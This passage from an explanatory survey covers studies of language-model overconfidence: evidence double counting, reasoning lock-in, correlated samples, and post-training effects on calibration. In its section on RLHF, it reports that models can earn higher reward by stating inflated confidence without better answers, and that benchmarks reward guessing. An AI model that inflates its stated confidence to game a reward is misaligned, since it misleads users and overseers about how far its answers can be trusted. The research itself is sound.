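Haiku did not treat labelled copies as new reports either. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase whose label identified the original. Haiku's log odds moved further for a new report than for a copy, and the difference was 1.2 to 2.8 times as large as it should have been. Haiku apparently distinguished copies from new reports, but it overestimated how much information the new ones added.

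### An instruction to count each source once

If a model double counts, the obvious remedy is to tell it not to. Shao and colleagues repeated the puzzles with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. This is exactly right when the later reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they are not. The table shows the typical distance between each model's answers and the exact probability, in percentage points (the root mean square error):

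| Model | Independent reports, no instruction | Independent reports, with instruction | Pure copies, no instruction | Pure copies, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 25 | 17 | 16 |

The instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's errors when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, it made Haiku's answers worse and led Opus and Sol, which had been right, to answer incorrectly. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every puzzle, so the instruction itself caused their errors.

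Luna improved slightly on the independent reports, although it hardly ever followed the instruction. It matched the rule in only one of the 415 puzzles where the rule and the prior gave different answers. The extra sentence apparently just made it repeat the prior less often.

A gentler note told the models that copies add no information and warned them against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm but helped little. Shao and colleagues cite a similar side effect from *Copies or Sources?*, where statements about the sources could make models give less weight to documents that were not copies.

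### When the prompt leaves out the correlation

Real articles do not include the values of a, e and δ. In a follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues withheld these numbers and described the correlation only as low, moderate, high or very high. The prompt still gave the accuracy of a single report and each report's source.

Opus and Sol could no longer calculate the exact probability, and the number of their answers within 0.001 of it fell from 998 each to 319 and 435. But they did not start to double count on any large scale:

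| Model | Weight of three agreeing reports, "moderate" correlation | Weight of three agreeing reports, "high" correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight for the hidden values | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.86 | 1.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Opus gave slightly too much weight to the agreeing reports, and Sol was very close to the correct weight on average. Haiku gave the reports nearly the same weight whether their correlation was described in words as moderate or high. Shao and colleagues ran this version later than the main test, and through a different service for Opus and Haiku, so small differences between the two runs may have other causes.

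Even here, the models were told which reports shared a source. A chatbot that searches the web usually has to infer this, and sometimes it cannot, because copied and independent reports can look exactly alike. The success of Opus and Sol shows that a language model need not add up evidence as naive Bayes does, but not that these models can recognise an unlabelled reprint.

### Evidence that counts for too little

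Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that language models do not simply add the full weight of each new message to their earlier conclusions, as naive Bayes would. They ran more than ten million trials with 12 models, first measuring the probability a model assigned to each possible answer and then showing it an answer from an outside source. For example, a model might correctly calculate 4 × 28 + 15 as 127 and then be told that a calculator gives 137.

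In their account, the log odds of the outside answer against the model's own answer become

final log odds = w × earlier log odds + weight of the new evidence

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, which gives a model's earlier conclusions full weight. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for every model measured, so the models gave their earlier conclusions too little weight.

This can cause overconfidence even without repetition. Suppose a model gives its own answer odds of 9 to 1 over a calculator's, and the correct likelihood ratio for the calculator's result is also 9. The two should cancel, leaving each answer at 50%. With w at 0.4, the model gives the calculator's answer a probability of 79%. If the calculator agrees with the model, the same discount makes the model underconfident, and it reports 96% when the correct probability is 99%.

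Kawada and Kellis also report that evidence in sequence is sub-additive: several messages together move the model less than the sum of their separate effects. In their formula, the model discounts its earlier conclusion, which already includes the first message, when the second arrives. If w is 0.4 each time, two equally strong messages count as 1.4 messages, three count as 1.56, and no number of them can count as more than 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

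This adds too little for independent messages and too much for copies, which should add nothing. The excess from copies has a limit, though, whereas the log odds of naive Bayes grow with every copy. A model that follows this formula would double count the first few repetitions and then almost stop. But the formula applies to messages that arrive one after another, so it may not hold for a prompt that contains all the reports at once, as in the puzzles of Shao and colleagues.

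### Copies in the training data

All these experiments put the repeated reports in the prompt. But researchers often measure overconfidence with questions that come without documents, such as trivia or science problems. Repetition in the prompt cannot explain high stated confidence on those questions, so if double counting is responsible, it must have happened during training.

A language model could double count reports that are repeated in its training data. Suppose ten journalists independently investigate when a meeting took place. Six report that it was on Tuesday and four that it was on Wednesday. A news agency distributes one of the Wednesday reports, and 97 outlets publish it, so 100 of the 106 published articles say Wednesday. A model that has learned to predict these articles will give "Wednesday" a token probability of about 94%, although six of the ten journalists reported Tuesday.

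This error differs from that of naive Bayes because training on log loss fits all the weights together. The 94% is the correct prediction of what the next article will contain, but it is wrong as the probability that the meeting took place on Wednesday. Developers can reduce the problem by deleting near-identical texts before training, but a filter like the one that Metales and colleagues tested would not remove any reworded versions.

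Metales and colleagues tried to measure how copied reports affect learning by simulating a model that keeps learning from the news. A second language model, acting as a judge, decided which claims the simulated model should accept. Across four judges, showing the judge only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. In a second experiment, they inserted claims into 15,084 real articles. With phi4 as the judge, acceptance of copied lies fell from 57–67% to 9%. Since the lies had not changed, the extra copies must have made the judge more likely to accept them. But the judge read those copies in its prompt, so these results aren't evidence about what happens when a model trains on them.

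Churina and colleagues (2025), whose work Metales and colleagues summarize, provide more direct evidence. They continued training Qwen 2.5 models on texts with a growing share of false claims, and the models' beliefs changed much more often as that share rose. Frequency in the training data therefore matters, but the study did not test whether models give copies the same weight as independent texts.

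Many base models are well calibrated, which is a reason to doubt that copies in the training data are the main cause of overconfidence in assistants. Developers make an assistant from a base model that was trained on the same copies. If those copies made the assistant overconfident, the base model should usually be overconfident too.

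## Whether language models treat their own reasoning and samples as new evidence

In the experiments so far, the repeated reports came from outside the model, but a model can also generate the repetition. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each new token depends on the text before it. If a model settles on an answer early, writes reasoning shaped by that answer and then uses that reasoning as further evidence, the first guess would count several times, like the clinic's test result after the clerk copied it into extra columns. This could explain high stated confidence even on questions that come without documents.

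### A guess and three steps that follow from it

Suppose a model's first guess is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The model then writes three steps of reasoning that merely follow from the guess. If it credits each step with a likelihood ratio of 2, its confidence rises to 92%:

| Stage | Odds | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| After one step | 3 | 75% | 60% |
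| After two steps | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| After three steps | 12 | 92% | 60% |

Accuracy stays at 60% because no step changes the answer. The correct likelihood ratio for each step is 1, since the model would have written equally supportive steps for a wrong guess.

A reasoning step should raise a model's confidence in its guess only if the step could have counted against the guess. Suppose a model is 60% confident in a guess and checks it in three independent ways, each of which supports 80% of right guesses and 40% of wrong ones. Each passed check has a likelihood ratio of 2, and 92% of the guesses that pass all three are right. But only a third of guesses pass all three, and a failed check lowers the model's confidence. Real reasoning steps probably fall between checks like these and steps that would support any guess. If a step supports 90% of right guesses and 75% of wrong ones, its likelihood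 ratio is 1.2, and three independent steps of this kind that all support the guess justify a confidence of 72%.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formalizes the toy case as "hypothesis lock-in". In its simplified account, a model draws a first hypothesis, generates every later token in light of it, and bases its confidence on how consistent the reasoning is. Confidence then tends to rise as the reasoning gets longer, while accuracy depends only on the first hypothesis.

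Their experiment gives this account little support. They put 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and expected its ECE to fall with a little reasoning and rise with a lot. Instead it fell from 0.104 with a light reasoning budget to 0.050 with a medium budget and 0.015 with a heavy one. They also report average confidence more than 25 points above accuracy at every budget. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

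### Changes in confidence that anyone could predict

Researchers can look for empty steps without knowing the right answers. A rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next update, because if it expected the next step to make it more confident, it should already be more confident. Strictly speaking, the condition applies to the average change:

expected confidence after the next step = confidence now

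Statisticians call this the martingale property. With the genuine checks described above, a guess held with 60% confidence has a 64% chance of passing the first check, which raises confidence to 75%, and a 36% chance of failing, which lowers it to 33%. The average, weighted by the two probabilities, is still 60%. In the toy case every step raises confidence, so the change is entirely predictable.

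He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a test. They fitted a straight line to many updates:

change in belief = constant + M × belief before the change

If the reasoning is rational, M should be zero. A positive M means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a debating forum and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step on a scale from 0 to 1.

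M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These effects are much smaller than in the toy case, where one step takes a belief from 60% to 75%. If beliefs move away from 50% at the average rate for opinions, a 60% belief reaches 61% after one step and 77% after ten. At the average rate for forecasts, it reaches 64% after ten.

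Random errors in GPT-4o's scores can't explain the positive values, because an initial score that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, which pushes M down. But M alone doesn't show which belief was wrong, since a model that starts too cautiously and then moves to the correct probability would also have a positive M. On the forecasts, combinations with a higher M tended to have worse Brier scores. At an M of about 0.04, the typical Brier score was worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. This suggests that the later beliefs were too extreme.

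When He and colleagues had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a forecast, none of the 18 values of M differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative. The same procedure did not help with papers, where all 18 values were positive. One-sided reasoning may therefore explain part of the effect, at least on forecasts. A model that looks mainly for arguments on one side, and doesn't correct for this, will become too confident even if every argument is new and correct.

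The positive values and the finding by Kawada and Kellis that models give their earlier conclusions too little weight can both hold. They measured what happens when an outside source contradicts or confirms an answer, and a model could give way too easily to an outside source yet still drift toward its own view when it reasons alone.

### Larger reasoning budgets

If empty steps raise confidence, a model that writes more of them should become more overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets users limit the number of reasoning tokens. They used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels its confidence in many statements as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers removed the labels, asked the model to guess them and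 coded the guesses from 0 to 3.

On the climate statements, the model's average guess was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a second data set, where the labels show how sure an international agency is that something causes cancer, the average guess went from 15.6% too high to 35.6% too high with a budget of 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements first rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

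These figures fit the toy case if the model wrote arguments for each statement and then counted them as evidence. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may have introduced circular arguments, but they did not test this. They also had the model estimate how confident the scientists were in a statement, not how likely its own guess about the label was to be right.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured the stated confidence of four reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering. The models often gave more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. For two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning.

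The effect depended on the questions. On the GPQA science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. As in the toy case, the additional reasoning on SimpleQA raised confidence but produced few additional right answers.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at all three reasoning levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From low to high reasoning, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This isn't strong evidence for the toy case, because a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model first guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions at random, with 50% confidence, and then finds evidence that lets it answer 80% of them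 correctly, with 80% confidence. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence rises from 50% to 80% on the questions it gets wrong both times.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model's answer and reasoning to a new session of the same model, with no new outside evidence, and asked for its confidence in the answer. A neutral request slightly increased average ECE and raised some stated confidences, as if the reasoning counted as support. A request to look for flaws usually reduced average ECE. It made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident but Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The effect of the reasoning on a model's confidence therefore depends on the request, and is separate from any extra confidence that models give to answers labelled as their own.

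### Reasoning that improves calibration

Other studies found that reasoning made stated confidence more accurate. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows three pairs on two sets of factual questions:

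| Questions | Ordinary and reasoning model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4% | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% | 68.7% | 0.130 | 0.104 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
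| NonambigQA | GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 64.0% | 57.0% | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% | 45.2% | 0.302 | 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models had a lower ECE than their ordinary counterparts even though they were less accurate, so better calibration did not depend on better answers. Part of the difference in calibration may come from post-training, which differed within each pair. But Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, was also much better calibrated with reasoning on.

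The toy case predicts that confidence should move further from accuracy as the reasoning continues. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning models' calibration instead improved steadily throughout the reasoning. The ordinary assistants' calibration showed no clear trend and sometimes got worse.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen answered "Cleisthenes" to a question about ancient Greece at every point where the researchers interrupted it. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles instead and rose again when it rejected him. When the researchers removed such alternatives and changes of course from the reasoning, calibration became significantly worse. Asking a model to reason explicitly about its confidence helped only a little.

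Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that longer reasoning lowered models' stated confidence. They gave models puzzles with several solutions, such as finding every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. They asked for all the solutions and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared that confidence with the share of solutions the model had found. On timetabling puzzles, the expected calibration error with brief reasoning was above 78% for all three model families. It was at least 18 points lower with long reasoning, but stayed above 56% for the open-weight models.

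These puzzles favour long reasoning in a way that questions with one answer do not. Each new solution a model finds shows that its earlier list was incomplete, which is a good reason to be less sure that the new list is complete. The results show that stated confidence can fall as reasoning gets longer, but not that it would fall on SimpleQA.

### What the extra steps can add

Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that reason at length with models that do not, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. A model could benefit from considering a few alternatives and then gain nothing, or even get worse, by continuing.

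The questions matter too. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved a limit on what reasoning can add when a model has no access to outside sources. Let A be the correct answer and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; reasoning) ≤ I(A; trained model)

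If a model learned nothing about someone's birthday in training, no amount of reasoning will reveal the date. In other cases, the model has useful information that its first guess doesn't use. For example, it may be unable to guess the product of two large numbers but able to calculate it step by step. These steps can justify a likelihood ratio well above 1.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% (the model declined the remaining questions). Without it, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

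They also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without a search tool. When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points. 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined with less reasoning. In one case, the model started with "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a website it could not consult, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure". This is very close to the toy case, but it is one example from one model, and two other models declined more questions after longer reasoning.

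The limit is also consistent with Yoon and colleagues' results on trivia. Reasoning may be unable to retrieve a fact the model never learned, but it can still reveal how little the model learned about the subject. If a model generates three plausible names and can't rule any out, it has a reason to lower its confidence.

A test of newer models found serious overconfidence that did not increase with more reasoning. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models also gave a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing it. Depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, only 9% to 44% of the ranges contained the true figure.

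Across the nine models with adjustable reasoning, more reasoning produced wider ranges but had no significant effect on how often they contained the true figure, so calibration didn't improve. If empty reasoning steps were the main cause of the overconfidence, the ranges should have contained the true figure less often as the reasoning got longer. Some models answered fewer and easier questions when they reasoned little, but this would have made long reasoning look worse, so it can't be hiding such a decline.

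*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that as the models reasoned, the token probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Stated confidence and agreement among samples showed no systematic increase. Token probability rises because once a model has written that the answer must be B, "B" is the obvious next token, whether or not it is correct. The rise therefore does not show that the model counts its reasoning as evidence when it states its confidence.

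Researchers could test the toy case directly by picking the first guess at random from four options, having a model write steps in support of it and then asking the model how likely that guess is to be right. The average probability it gives should stay at 25%, and any excess would have to come from the steps. None of these studies did this, so the rising confidence that Lacombe and colleagues, Mei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues observed is consistent with double counting but does not establish it. The Martingale Score gives stronger evidence that models move further toward their existing view than Bayes' rule allows, but it does not show that they count the same evidence twice.

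### Agreement among repeated samples

A user who asks a model the same question ten times and gets the same answer each time may feel almost certain that it is correct. Here the model does not see its other answers, so only the person or program comparing them could be counting the same evidence twice.

Naive Bayes requires pieces of evidence to be independent given the truth. Repeated samples from one model don't meet that condition, because they all depend on the same training and can repeat the same misconception. They are independent given the model and the prompt, because each random draw has no effect on the next.

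Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On half of them it always gives the right answer, on 30% it always gives the wrong one, and on the other 20% it picks at random. A single answer is right 60% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. If ten answers to the same question match, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gives a 98% probability that the answer is right. The correct figure is 62.5%, because ten matching answers almost rule out a question on which the model picks at random but don't show whether it's one the model always gets right or one it always gets wrong.

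In log odds, the ten answers provide only as much evidence as 1.26 independent ones. The formula for the effective number of independent features gives nearly the same result. Two samples in this example have a correlation of 0.79 in whether they are right, so ten samples count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.79), or 1.23, independent ones. More samples would show more precisely what the model tends to answer, but not whether that answer is true.

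Such consistent errors are common, as Ding's results for GPT-4.1 on hard science questions showed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a study by Tan and colleagues (2025) of questions on which all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. A detector based on how much the samples varied scored 0.46 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples.

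In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) measured how much a researcher can learn about a model's general reliability from repeated samples. They studied rules that keep sampling until one answer has enough support. For each of 300 school-level problems and 150 competition problems, they took ten answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to find the most common one, and counted how many of 20 further answers matched it.

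| Problems | Correlation between samples | Most independent samples that one problem can be worth | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 0.44 | 2.3 | 97% |
| AIME (competition) | 0.48 | 2.1 | 38% |

The correlation arises because Haiku is consistent on some problems and not on others. No matter how many times a researcher samples one problem, the answers provide about as much information about Haiku's average consistency as two independent samples would. To learn more about that average, the researcher needs more problems.

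Ten matching answers to one question do not always have the weight of two, however. When samples are drawn separately from a single prompt, the correlation between them in Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's model is zero, and the usual rules correctly test whether Haiku favours an answer. These rules measure agreement with the most common answer, not with the truth. On 24% of the competition problems, an answer had enough support to satisfy one such rule, which shows only that Haiku would usually repeat those answers. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe also point out that samples that continue from the same partial reasoning are correlated even for a single prompt, but they did not measure by how much.

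Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes the wrong answers agree more often. Each of two Qwen3 models answered 1,171 problems eight times with reasoning switched on and eight times with it off. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If five answers are wrong and three of them are the same, with the other two different from each other, this probability is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.30. The averages for the larger model were:

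| Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning increased the probability on all five sets for the smaller model too. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the two columns cover different problems. When Althoubi kept only problems with at least two errors in each mode, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. (The larger model's AMC figures are the least reliable, with only seven such problems.)

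In these results, reasoning seems to have led separate samples to the same wrong conclusion. This fits poorly with the toy case, in which reasoning never changes the first guess. If the models had only defended their first guesses, their final answers would have been about as varied with reasoning as without it. Anyone who treats the samples as independent will count the shared error several times, and asking a second model may not help if it makes the same mistake.

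Reasoning did not make majority voting less useful overall, because it also made errors rarer. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample would make, whether or not the model reasoned.

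## Explanations from training and from how confidence is reported

According to the double-counting explanation, a language model weighs evidence incorrectly. According to the rival explanation, a base model's token probabilities are roughly right, but post-training and the way people ask the model for its confidence make the reported confidence less accurate. The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from experiments in which the model's confidence changes even though the question and answer stay the same.

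### Why next-word prediction favours calibration

A base model is trained to minimize log loss on the next token of its training text. As with logistic regression, a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss simply by adjusting its probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to its top answer on each of a large group of yes-or-no questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Its average log loss is 0.696. Lowering each probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673 without any new information about the individual questions.

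Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group a model's possible responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and define confidence as the total probability of the most likely group. A model is then perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if its log loss can't be reduced by adjusting its confidence based only on how high that confidence is, for example by lowering it to 60% whenever it is 70%.

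Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds the useful adjustments that are easy for the model to learn, which the theorem does not guarantee. To lower its confidence in "Paris", a model must change its probabilities from the first token onward, so it must be able to predict its own answer before it starts to write. That is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation.

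More than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, supported this account. The researchers drew 50 responses to each question and measured confidence by the agreement among them. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

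A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. To achieve low log loss, the model must spread probability over dates it cannot tell apart, so some of its answers will be false.

### Calibration before and after post-training

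One of the first signs that post-training harms calibration came in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined a model trained with reinforcement learning and found that it looked very miscalibrated. Dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. With two options, we would expect this if reinforcement learning had multiplied the log odds by 2.5, turning a probability of 60% into 73% and 80% into 97%.

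Temperature scaling would also correct the overconfidence of a naive Bayes classifier with copied features, so its success doesn't favour either explanation. The comparison with base models helps distinguish them, because a base model and the assistant made from it learned from the same text.

In a well-known example from 2023, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the model after reinforcement learning was not, as shown in OpenAI plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Post-training hardly changed average accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it on multiple-choice exam questions, although scores on some exams moved by 10 points or more.

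A simple calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Log loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose that training instead gives one point for each right answer. If the model chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

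which is highest when q is 1. The model should always answer A, so its token probability for A approaches 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%. In practice, developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, so the change is less extreme.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model of Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions to find out which stage of post-training affects calibration. One was trained on example conversations, still using log loss. The other was also trained on pairs of responses, to favour the one that people preferred. This last version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. In this case at least, abandoning log loss harmed calibration more than learning to behave like an assistant did.

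These results concern token probabilities and agreement among samples. A model that always answers A could still write "70%" when asked for its confidence, so these results alone don't explain why stated confidence is too high.

### Rewards for confident answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may help explain why language models report too much confidence. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They made two copies of a response and added a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected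 the response.

A language model can therefore get a higher reward by stating a higher number, without improving its answers. Leng and colleagues gave a set of common-sense questions to two models and to earlier versions of them that had not had this kind of training. The earlier versions reported a range of confidences, while the later ones mostly gave numbers near the top of the scale.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, ordinary RLHF reduced its ECE on four of the six test sets, because its accuracy improved. It raised Mistral 7B's ECE on five of the six, but by less than 0.02. If Llama was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That puts the average between 87% and 99% on the six test sets before RLHF, with a rise of at most 2 points afterward. Correcting the reward models'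 preference during training usually lowered ECE, but most of these models' overconfidence must have come from an earlier stage.

Benchmarks can also reward overconfidence. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher average score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will get models that guess.

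In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Only the variation between the answers revealed the model's uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Current grading gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model states a confidence of 20% or 99%, so it is a better explanation of why models guess than of the confidence they report.

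### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which divides a prompt into the user's and the assistant's parts. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each, and measured the token probability of every option. The table shows ECE for the base model, for the post-trained model with the same plain prompt and for the post-trained model in its usual chat format:

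| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% | 74% |

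Post-training made all six models more accurate but less calibrated. On average it raised ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. The questions were the same throughout, and the base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt, so repeated evidence in the prompt cannot explain the 0.131 increase.

The researchers then asked for a percentage instead of reading the token probabilities. They presented each option in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be right. Post-training again made calibration worse for every model, but the base models did badly too:

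| Model | ECE of stated confidence, base | ECE of stated confidence, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.677 |

The simplest version of the rival explanation, in which a calibrated model learns to exaggerate during post-training, therefore doesn't fit stated confidence. Base models already state poorly calibrated probabilities for their answers, even though their token probabilities are well calibrated. One reason is that log loss trains them to predict text. When a base model writes "90%" after an answer, it is predicting what a person would write there, and training never compares that number with how often the model itself is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a similar suggestion by Xiong and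 colleagues, that models imitate how people express certainty.

### Answers labelled as the model's own

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only who appeared to have given an answer. One prompt placed the answer in the assistant's part of the conversation and asked about "your answer", while the other placed it in the user's part and asked about "the answer". They did this for all four options, so at least three of the four answers labelled as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen.

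The models were more confident in answers with their own label, however they reported their confidence:

| Measure | Extra confidence with the model's own label | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The extra confidence varied widely between models. For the stated percentage, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, where it was 11.2 points for the stated percentage, and in tests without a list of options. It did not depend much on whether the answer was right. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers.

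An easy remedy suggested by the finding is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. This reduced the calibration error substantially, but not to zero. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers were labeled as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were labeled as the user's.

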